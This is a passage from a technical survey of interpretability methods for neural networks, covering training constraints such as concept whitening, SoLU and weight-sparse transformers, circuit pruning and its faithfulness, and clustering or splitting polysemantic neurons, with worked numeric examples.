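These methods are designed for a coarser separation than β-VAE is. Dividing variables into constant and changing groups, or shared and specific ones, is enough to animate a face without changing whose face it is. But each variable in the group that represents the face may still mix age, hair and lighting.

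## Constraining a network's own neurons during training

The methods in the previous section train a new generative model to get interpretable variables. Researchers have also added constraints to the training of ordinary classifiers and language models to make the network's own neurons easier to interpret. A constraint can act on a layer's axes, activations or weights. It may make the network less accurate. The network may also satisfy it without separating its concepts, for instance by moving some of them to parts of the network that nobody examines.

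### Matching axes to labelled concepts

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) choose in advance which concepts should have an axis. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and scale each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1. Chen and colleagues replace one of these layers with a module that also removes the correlations between channels and then rotates the result.

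The angle between two concepts means little until the data are centred. Suppose a layer has two channels, and pictures of dogs give the activations (11, 10) while pictures of cars give (10, 11). Their cosine similarity is 0.995, as if dogs and cars were nearly the same. After we subtract the average, (10.5, 10.5), the two vectors point in opposite directions. Correlated channels cause a similar problem, because the data then form a long, narrow cloud in which unrelated concepts can lie in almost the same direction.

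The module computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

output = Qᵀψ(z)

Here z is the list of channel activations at one position in the image, μ is its average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. The first step, called whitening, gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction. Rotating whitened data leaves it white, since (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀW, so the rotation Q is free for another purpose. Chen and colleagues collect example images of each concept. If mⱼ is the average whitened activation for concept j, they look for axes qⱼ that maximise

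Σⱼ qⱼ · mⱼ

while staying at right angles to one another. Training alternates between two tasks. On every batch of images it adjusts the network's weights to improve classification, and after every 20 batches it adjusts Q to improve the match with the concepts.

The concept step changes only Q, which is a rotation, so it can't change the angle between two concepts' averages. Suppose those averages are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. Even the best rotation leaves each concept with an average of 0.95 on its own axis and 0.32 on the other's. The classification objective doesn't directly reward pulling the two concepts apart. Like any rotation, Q also can't separate concepts in superposition.

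The module barely reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues inserted it into four networks that other researchers had trained to recognise types of places, then trained the networks for one more pass over the data. Each run used three randomly chosen concepts, such as "person" or "airplane". Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and two of the four networks improved slightly.

With the module in the 16th layer of ResNet18, the ten images that most activated each axis all showed that axis's concept. In the second layer, the top images for "airplane" generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, but lower in deeper ones. Chen and colleagues consider this a discovery about how the network builds up a concept. It also means that an axis may respond to something other than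 what its label describes, since the label comes from the images used to determine the axis.

In a test with seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.05 with the module and about 0.74 in a standard network. Similarity within each concept fell too, so the ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them is a fairer measure of separation. That ratio was 0.35 with the module and 0.94 without it, which still clearly favours the module. The module's figures imply that two images of the same concept had an average similarity of only about 0.14 in the whitened layer. The layer's remaining axes, usually hundreds of them, have no assigned concept.

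### Constraints on activations

Constraining activations does not require labelled examples of each concept. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Zhang, Wu and Zhu add a loss (a penalty to be minimized during training) for each filter in a late convolutional layer. The loss compares the filter's map of activations with a set of templates. Most templates have a single peak, each at a different position, and one is low everywhere. The loss is small if the filter produces one clear peak on images of one category and stays low on images of other categories.

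A filter that responds to both the heads and the paws of cats produces several peaks and fits no template well, so training pushes it towards a single part. Nobody has to mark heads or paws in the images. But the loss also builds in the assumption that a concept produces a single peak. Fur covers most of a cat, so a filter that responded only to fur would have no single peak and would do badly under this loss.

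For language models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). Their function, SoLU, multiplies each pre-activation by its share of a total:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the pre-activations of four neurons are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron outputs 3.79. If all four are 2, each neuron outputs 0.5. A concept that uses one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over many neurons shrinks. After this change, more neurons each responded to a single recognisable concept, and the models predicted text about as well as before.

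However, the models needed an extra normalisation step after SoLU to keep that performance. This step rescales the activations, so a pattern that SoLU has made small can become large again. Elhage and colleagues found signs that some concepts reached the rest of the network in this way, as small activations spread over many neurons. SoLU may therefore have made some concepts easier to interpret while hiding others more deeply, and counting interpretable neurons would measure only the first effect.

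### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried constraining the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code with nearly all their weights at zero. A neuron with few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few of the numbers, called channels, that make up the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

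One training step works as follows:

1. Update all the weights with the usual gradient method.
2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed share of the weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the others to zero.

For example, if the share kept is one half and the updated weights are 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, the result is 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The next update still applies to the zeros, so a weight can become nonzero again if that update makes it large enough. The model starts with all its weights available, and the share kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, so that about a quarter are nonzero at each point where the limit applies.

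Weight sparsity makes it harder for features to share dimensions but doesn't prevent it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, three features shared two dimensions by pointing in directions 120 degrees apart. Two of those directions need two nonzero weights each, so a strict enough limit on nonzero weights would rule this arrangement out. Two features could still share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, as in h = x₁ − x₂, because each needs only one weight.

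Leo Gao distinguishes three kinds of sparsity in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, while circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most others. Weight sparsity directly produces circuit sparsity if one treats the model's neurons and residual channels as its features. SoLU encourages only activation sparsity, so neurons that are easy to interpret individually could still interact in complicated ways.

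### Pruning a model to a circuit

To see whether the sparse models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. They then searched for the smallest circuit that can do each task.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another, has three nodes and two edges.

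Each node i gets a number τᵢ that determines whether it stays:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ if τᵢ > 0, and x̃ᵢ = x̄ᵢ otherwise

Here x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training data, so discarding a node means replacing its activation with that average. An optimiser adjusts all the τᵢ together to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stays. Gradient descent can't train the switch directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the researchers use the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. Finally, they adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

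Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model does depend on them. When the researchers made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

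The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and relies on an attention head. In an attention head, the current token has a query, and every token up to that point has a key and a value. The head compares the query with each key and outputs an average of the values, weighted toward the tokens whose keys match best.

In the model's first MLP block, one neuron is positive on both kinds of quotation mark. A second is positive on double quotation marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to form its keys and the second to form its values. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head gives most weight to the opening quotation mark and copies its type. If that mark gets a matching score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0, it receives 98% of the weight, and the output is close to +1 for a double quotation mark or −1 for a single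 one.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, nine of them in this circuit. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing in code unrelated to the task. Some are monosemantic over the whole training distribution, but others are not.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages this channel over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1, the average is 0.2 for a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens, and 0.1 for a flat list of the same length. A later head compares the average with a threshold.

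This mechanism should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so a nested list should look flat. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake, in which the full model treated a flat list as nested. Predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, because it tests the explanation on the complete model.

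These were favourable cases, however. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly interpretable. On harder tasks, nodes often carry parts of several concepts, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes also convey information through the size of their activation, as the bracket average does, so knowing when they are active isn't enough to explain them.

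### Cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Leo Gao describes having to train a special model as a drawback that the researchers accept in return for very clean circuits.

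To get around this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP block, a bridge translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder turns dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest results, and its decoder is a linear map back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed runs, in which one model handles the early layers and the other handles the rest.

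The bridge lets researchers change one interpretable channel in the sparse model and translate that change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's channel for quotation type to "single". The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

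These tests used small four-layer models, and the researchers picked the channels by hand. The results show that a direction in the dense model affects the expected behaviour, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse one.

Dense models may also be easier to interpret than this approach implies. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 100 neurons in ordinary language models without additional training. Those circuits are larger than the 12-node circuit for closing strings, but the tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison.

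### Are the circuits faithful?

A pruned circuit can give the right answers without working as the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small models on simple stories and repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment with three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, as in the original experiment. On the third, the advantage was smaller and not all the sparse models had it. Drori then looked for signs that pruning creates circuits instead of revealing them.

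In one test, the model had to produce "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman, a rule that no sensible model has learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes.

Parts of the circuits also worked differently in the full model. For the pronoun task, an attention head in the full model gave most weight to the person's name, but in the pruned model it gave equal weight to every token. One node distinguished questions from statements after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

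The last test used sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. In these sentences, a model can find the right pronoun by using the first person's name or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model must have used the first name, because it was right 81% of the time when the genders matched. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second name and failed when the genders matched.

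A commenter on the post, who had seen similar results with another method, suggested how this happens. Suppose two nodes contribute +5 and −5 to the score of "is" after a man's name. These cancel out, so the full model never predicts "is". If pruning removes only the second node, the remaining +5 makes the model confidently predict "is", which is wrong but fits the nonsense task. A large network has so many nodes that an optimiser can find such combinations for almost any behaviour.

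The commenter proposes letting an opponent restore whichever discarded nodes make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the opponent would restore the −5 and expose the false circuit. The opponent needs restrictions, or it could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

It is unclear how far the objection applies to the original circuits. Drori replaced discarded activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that using the mean might have been more faithful. With the mean, even the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. Another commenter had generally found that the mean gave smaller circuits. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors of the full model, whereas many of Drori's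 circuits failed a similar test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights without pruning the model. They set one weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact and record which predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify where in the text the weight matters. One program checks whether the token is "import" or "from".

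To score a program f, the researchers restore the weight only where f says it matters. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L₁ its loss without the weight, and L_f its loss with the weight restored in those places. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

They also restore the weight only where f does not apply and calculate the recovery again, which they call the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. For example, suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where f applies gives a loss of 2.001, and restoring it only elsewhere gives 2.009, the recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

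The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that pass. The last column requires a reliable average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
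| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model scores about six times as high as the other. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model lack a reliable description. The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which matches none of these columns. Changing the language model that writes the programs also shifts the percentages by up to 30 points, although the four models stay in the same order.

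Many of the successful programs just check for certain tokens. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has separate input weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. A weight that matters only inside an open string would probably fail the test even if its role were simple, because the programs rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. The descriptions also specify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

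### Forcing neurons to be selective

Leavitt and Morcos tested directly whether image classifiers benefit from selective neurons. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they added the class selectivity index to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

A positive α rewards channels that respond mainly to one class, and a negative α penalises them. The average weights all the convolutional layers equally and excludes the output layer, which has to be selective. Training with a negative α can test whether a network can learn to do without selective neurons, whereas removing them from a finished network shows only whether that network relies on them.

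They first trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With α at 0, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the constraint, and it fell when selectivity went below about 0.10. In ResNet20, trained on another set of small photographs, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points.

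Increasing selectivity significantly lowered the accuracy of ResNet18 even at the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. Most channels were still active on at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already fallen. Inactivity on nearly every image, which can also give a channel a high index, therefore does not explain the drop.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the networks with low selectivity had only rotated their selective directions away from the channels, as in the 45-degree example in the first section. They compared the networks using a measure that ignores rotations, and the constrained and unconstrained networks still differed. They also searched each layer for the weighted combinations of channels with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers,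 where it barely changed. For the most part, then, the penalty did more than move selectivity into other directions.

These results are a strong reason not to assume that interpretable neurons make a network work better. They are weaker evidence against monosemantic neurons, because selectivity for a class is a different property. A neuron that responds only to curves is monosemantic, but its selectivity index is low because curves occur in pictures of many classes. Rewarding selectivity would push such a neuron towards a single class and make it less useful for recognising the others. The reward can also favour polysemantic neurons, because one that responds to two classes out of many can still have an index close to 1.

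The effect on accuracy depends on what a constraint prevents the network from doing. Concept whitening lowers accuracy only slightly because the next layer can undo a rotation, so the network can still use the same information. Weight sparsity removes most of the available connections, and the models need far more computing power to make up for it. Rewarding class selectivity discourages the features shared by several classes that a classifier needs in its early layers. Leavitt and Morcos studied only convolutional image classifiers and caution that other tasks and datasets may give different results.

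## Finding the separate concepts inside one trained neuron

Training constraints such as weight sparsity only help people with the resources to train a new model. For an existing network, researchers can instead take one polysemantic neuron and sort the inputs that activate it into groups, one per concept.

Most methods for finding the separate concepts in a neuron collect the inputs that activate it most, describe each input by a list of numbers, and cluster similar lists. Each cluster is a candidate concept, which a person or a language model names by looking at the inputs in it. The methods differ mainly in which numbers they use to describe an input. This choice matters because two photographs can be similar in one description and very different in another.

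### Clustering the activations of a layer

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, describe an image by the activations of every neuron in the layer. They studied a layer near the end of Inception V3, an image classifier. The layer has 2,048 channels, which they treat as neurons, and they average each channel over all positions to get 2,048 numbers per image. The method has four steps:

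1. From a sample of 130 images per ImageNet class, take the 100 that activate the neuron most.
2. Treat each of these images as its own cluster, and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold. Count the clusters that remain.
3. Divide the images into that number of clusters again with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the cluster with the nearest average. Remove outliers, and discard any cluster with fewer than five images.
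4. Average the activations in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction for each concept.

Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports. With a threshold of 15, step 2 also found a third cluster of three images with a net-like pattern, which step 3 removed because it was too small. Only 52 of the 100 images remained at the end. Feature visualisation produced nothing recognisable for the neuron itself. For the apple direction it produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and for the sports direction, large green squares like playing fields.

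Another neuron responded to peacocks and vans, and a third to toilet paper rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. A neuron that responded to elliptical shapes gave a single cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed.

They also tested the directions on eight people, three of them experts. In four questions, participants had to pick out the image that came from a different direction, and everyone got all four right. In another four, they judged whether a given label fitted a set of images, and they said it did in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The exception was a participant who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". The researchers used the first eight neurons in the layer to avoid picking favourable cases. Still, the test was tiny, and picking out the different image was easy when, for example, it was a football pitch among apples. The results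 show that the images in a cluster belong together, but not that the clusters account for everything the neuron responds to.

### Why backgrounds can mislead

A layer's activations describe everything in an image, including things that have no effect on the neuron under study. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, argue that this leads to bad clusters, and they cluster attributions instead. For each image, they measure how much each unit i in the preceding layer contributed to the neuron's activation a, using activation times gradient:

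Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂a/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of unit i. For an active ReLU neuron this is wᵢAᵢ, so a unit with a weight of zero contributes nothing, however active it is.

Suppose the preceding layer has four units, which detect cats, cars, grass and sky. Our neuron has weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so it responds to cats and cars. Four other neurons in its layer copy the four signals. The table shows four photographs with large backgrounds.

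| Photograph | Activations in the neuron's layer (our neuron, cat, car, grass, sky) | Attributions from the preceding layer (cat, car, grass, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on grass | 1, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat against the sky | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Car on grass | 1, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Car against the sky | 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The activations for the cat on grass are at a distance of 1.41 from those for the car on grass, but 2.83 from those for the other cat. Dividing the photographs into two clusters by activations would therefore separate grass from sky, while using attributions would separate cats from cars.

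A neuron can respond to the same thing in different images even when the activations for those images look very different. Dreyer and colleagues found this in a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The images that activate it also contain things like airplanes and boats, which change the activations.

The example also casts doubt on a result that O'Mahony and colleagues offer in support of their directions. They report that the images in a cluster are much more similar to the cluster's direction than to the neuron's own axis. In the table, the cat on grass has a cosine similarity of 0.41 to the neuron's axis and 0.82 to the average of the two cat photographs. But its similarity to the average of the two car photographs is 0.61, so even the wrong direction is closer to the image than the neuron's axis is. This happens because both averages include the backgrounds.

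### Comparing the two kinds of clusters

Dreyer and colleagues tested their method on the layer before the output in three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They took the 100 images that most activated each neuron and used k-means to divide the images' attributions into clusters, usually two. This separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard in another.

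To score the clusters, the researchers cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and computed its CLIP embedding. Embeddings should be close together within a good cluster and far from those in other clusters. Clusters based on attributions scored better than those based on activations on all three networks, for every cluster count from two to five. Their scores were close to those of clusters based on DINOv2 embeddings of the cropped images, which take more computing power to obtain.

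Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is an imperfect standard for scoring how well a method separates a neuron's concepts. One neuron appears to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate what looks different to us or what the model treats as different.

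Bağcı and colleagues made a later comparison in a layer of DINOv2, while testing a neuron-splitting method that also begins by clustering attributions. Besides k-means, they used HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points without being given their number and leaves out points that don't clearly belong to one. The table gives the coherence score C, the correlation between a unit's activations and those predicted from a one-concept label, and the ranking by three vision-language models.

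| What they clustered | Algorithm | Coherence C | Correlation with prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weights divided at random) | None | 36% | 0.13 | 4 |
| Activations | k-means | 79% | 0.27 | 5 |
| Activations | HDBSCAN | 80% | 0.26 | 3 |
| Attributions | k-means | 53% | 0.36 | 2 |
| Attributions | HDBSCAN | 65% | 0.34 | 1 |

Clustering activations scores much higher on coherence, but coherence measures similarity between those same activations, so it favours units built from them. Clustering attributions does better on the other two measures, and the vision-language models ranked one of the activation methods below random division. Bağcı and colleagues also turned the two kinds of clusters into units in different ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of what was clustered. Together with the ResNet results, it is still good evidence for using attributions.

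Attributions also have weaknesses. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each concept reaches the neuron through its own set of earlier units, and they look back only one layer. If a single unit in that layer already responds to both cats and cars, the two kinds of photograph can have identical attributions, and no clustering algorithm will separate them. One concept can also produce two clusters, for example if a neuron detects dogs by their faces in some photographs and by their paws in others. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering attributions from all the earlier layers in future work.

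### How many inputs to use

Examining only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can hide a concept completely. If a neuron's activation is usually about 10 for cats and 6 for cars, and the dataset has many cat pictures, the neuron's top 100 images may not include a single car. The 100 images that O'Mahony and colleagues used for each neuron were less than 0.1% of their sample. Gupta and Kumar used only 50 patches per channel, and they acknowledge that they may miss concepts that activate a channel only moderately.

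Bağcı and colleagues include much weaker activations, using between 60,000 and 400,000 of a neuron's strongest activations in the experiments on this layer. However, the weaker responses may be harder to interpret. As with Network Dissection, the method can't detect a concept that is missing from the dataset.

### How many concepts to look for

K-means always returns the number of clusters the user specifies. With two clusters specified, it will split the pictures for a neuron that responds only to coral into two groups of coral pictures, and it will force three concepts into two clusters, as happened with at least two of the ResNet-50 neurons. A class of very similar pictures can also take up a whole cluster. Dreyer and colleagues describe neurons for which this happened with lacewings or buckeyes, leaving all the other pictures in the second cluster.

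Using more clusters makes each one look purer, even if the extra divisions mean nothing. Suppose eight images lie along a line at 0, 0, 1, 1, 10, 10, 11 and 11. With two clusters, the average distance is 0.67 within a cluster and 10 between clusters. With four, the average within a cluster falls to 0, but the average between clusters also falls, to 7, because some neighbouring images are now in different clusters. Dreyer and colleagues often saw the distance between clusters fall as they added more, and they take this as a sign that most of the neurons are fairly monosemantic.

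Other methods determine the number of clusters partly from the data. Gupta and Kumar keep the number that best separates the patches, usually two or three for channels with a high Polysemanticity Index. Their search starts at two, so it can't return one. Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which can return a single cluster, in which case they leave the neuron unchanged. But the user sets the minimum cluster size, and a lower minimum gives more clusters. Bağcı and colleagues adjust this minimum, or the number of inputs, to get roughly as many units as the methods they compare with.

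This makes cluster counts a risky way to estimate how common polysemantic neurons are. In ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues saw a larger benefit from clustering in only a few hundred of 2,048 neurons. In one of their experiments, Bağcı and colleagues found more than one cluster for 673 of 768 neurons. The two studies used different networks, but also different rules for what counts as a separate cluster.

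### When a split is only a finer version of one concept

Neuron 1 in Inception V3 responds to underwater scenes. With a clustering threshold of 15, O'Mahony and colleagues got one cluster of general scenes, such as coral, and another of scuba divers. Above about 17, the two clusters merge. Whether the neuron has one concept or two therefore depends on how fine a distinction the user wants, which they present as a useful control. They suggest that concepts may vary continuously rather than being separate.

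For neuron 35, a threshold of 20 would treat underwater scenes as one concept while still separating apples from sports, which remain separate up to a threshold of about 28. Most people would want that result, but it doesn't make 20 a good threshold in general. O'Mahony and colleagues say the threshold needs adjusting for each layer.

The right distance threshold for merging clusters also depends on the number of images. The clustering uses Ward's method, which merges the clusters whose combination adds the least variance. In the usual implementation, the distance at which two clusters merge grows with their size. Using four times as many images with the same spread would double this distance, so a threshold chosen for 100 images would produce too many clusters with 400.

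A person has to judge whether the divers and the coral are one concept or two, as with the metrics discussed earlier. It would help to check whether the rest of the network treats the two groups differently, but clustering the inputs to one neuron doesn't measure this.

### Clustering text and descriptions

For text, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a similar method. It samples texts at several high percentiles of a neuron's activation, rather than only the texts that activate the neuron most. It then embeds each text, divides the embeddings into a preset number of clusters with k-means, and labels each cluster. Like the CLIP embeddings that Gupta and Kumar use, these embeddings describe what an input contains, whether or not the neuron responds to it. For example, a single word in a sentence may activate the neuron, while the embedding reflects the topic of the whole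 sentence.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions instead of inputs. A language model looks at texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a broad description covering every plausible cause of the activation. It then breaks the description into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups the conditions by their embeddings. For each group, the model rewrites one explanation several times, using a score for how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations.

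In four layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, the averages were between 2.2 and 2.5. Rewriting the explanations using feedback raised the prediction score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in one layer of Llama. This shows that feedback improves the explanations, but it doesn't show that the number of concepts is right, because rewriting never changes the number of groups. A more detailed first description could produce more groups, and a concept missing from it can't get a group. Liu and colleagues also note that the results may depend on the quality and variety of the texts.

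### Virtual neurons

Dreyer and colleagues call each cluster a "virtual" neuron. They assign a new image to a virtual neuron by computing the image's attributions and choosing the cluster with the nearest average. In the example with cats and cars, the two averages are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). An image with attributions of (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) is 0.22 from the first and 1.20 from the second, so it counts as a cat. This removes much of the ambiguity, because someone reading the neuron now knows that a cat activated it.

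An image with both a cat and a car has attributions of (1, 1, 0, 0), which are equally far from both averages. The cat and the car each contribute half of the neuron's activation of 2, but the method has to assign the image to one cluster.

Virtual neurons exist only in the analysis. The network still computes one activation for the original neuron and passes it to the next layer, so there is no separate "cat" activation to change. Setting the neuron to zero whenever an image falls in the cat cluster would also remove its response to any car in that image.

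Bağcı and colleagues criticise both PURE and the method of O'Mahony and colleagues on the grounds that feature visualisation and steering can't be applied directly to virtual units. Steering means changing a model's output by changing its internal activations. O'Mahony and colleagues did use feature visualisation on the directions they compute, so the criticism is too strong for those directions. One could also steer with such a direction by subtracting it from the layer's activations.

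The direction also includes whatever else the images in the cluster had in common. In the example, the average of the two cat photographs, scaled to length 1, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The photograph of a car on grass has a component of 1.5 along this direction, even though it contains no cat. Subtracting that component lowers our neuron's activation from 1 to 0.25, so an edit meant to remove cats would remove most of the neuron's response to the car.

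## Splitting a trained neuron without changing the model's output

A virtual neuron is only a label for some of a neuron's activations. Researchers can create separate units inside the network by dividing the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits and adding up the results. The network's output stays the same because a neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped.

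### Dividing the incoming weights

Suppose three units in a layer respond to the strokes of a digital clock's numbers, the texture of cauliflower florets, and brightness. A neuron in the next layer weights them 2, 2 and 1 and has no bias. We replace it with two subunits, one with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the other with (0, 2, 0.5). The table shows the results for four pictures.

| Picture | Strokes, florets, brightness | Original neuron | Clock subunit | Cauliflower subunit |
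|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.5, 0, 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Cauliflower | 0, 1.5, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Clock and cauliflower | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Very bright wall | 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The original neuron has the same value for the clock and the cauliflower, but the subunits distinguish them. They also handle the picture with both objects, which clustering would have to assign to a single virtual neuron. The subunits add up to the original for every possible picture, because their weights add up to the original weights:

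w⁽¹⁾ · x + w⁽²⁾ · x = (w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾) · x = w · x

The addition has to come before the nonlinear function. If two subunits have values of 3 and −1, their sum is 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. Applying ReLU to each subunit first would give 3 + 0 = 3.

An exact split can still be a poor one. In the bright wall example, each subunit keeps half of the brightness weight, so the clock subunit has a higher value for the wall than for the clock.

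It is easy to split a neuron in a way that preserves the output but separates nothing. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) proves that scaled copies of a neuron can replace the original. For example, a ReLU neuron without a bias can be replaced by two copies, one with all its incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by 0.6 and the other with all of them multiplied by 0.8. The copies then supply 0.36 and 0.64 of the neuron's original effect, which add up to 1. But both copies respond to the same inputs. This is why Lecomte and colleagues proposed not only duplicating neurons that represent several concepts by accident, but also adding noise and training the copies further.

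Some splits have a different purpose and don't preserve the output. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) divides a neuron's inputs among several sub-neurons so that no two share an input, then removes the smallest weights to keep the number of parameters the same. The goal is to test whether having more neurons reduces interference and improves performance.

### Splitting a channel with class labels

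*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer et al., 2025) uses class labels to decide which weights belong to which concept. The first step is to find channels that are relevant to more than one class. A channel is relevant to a class if, on more than 75% of the class's training images, it supplies more than 3% of the layer's attribution (activation times gradient) to that class's score.

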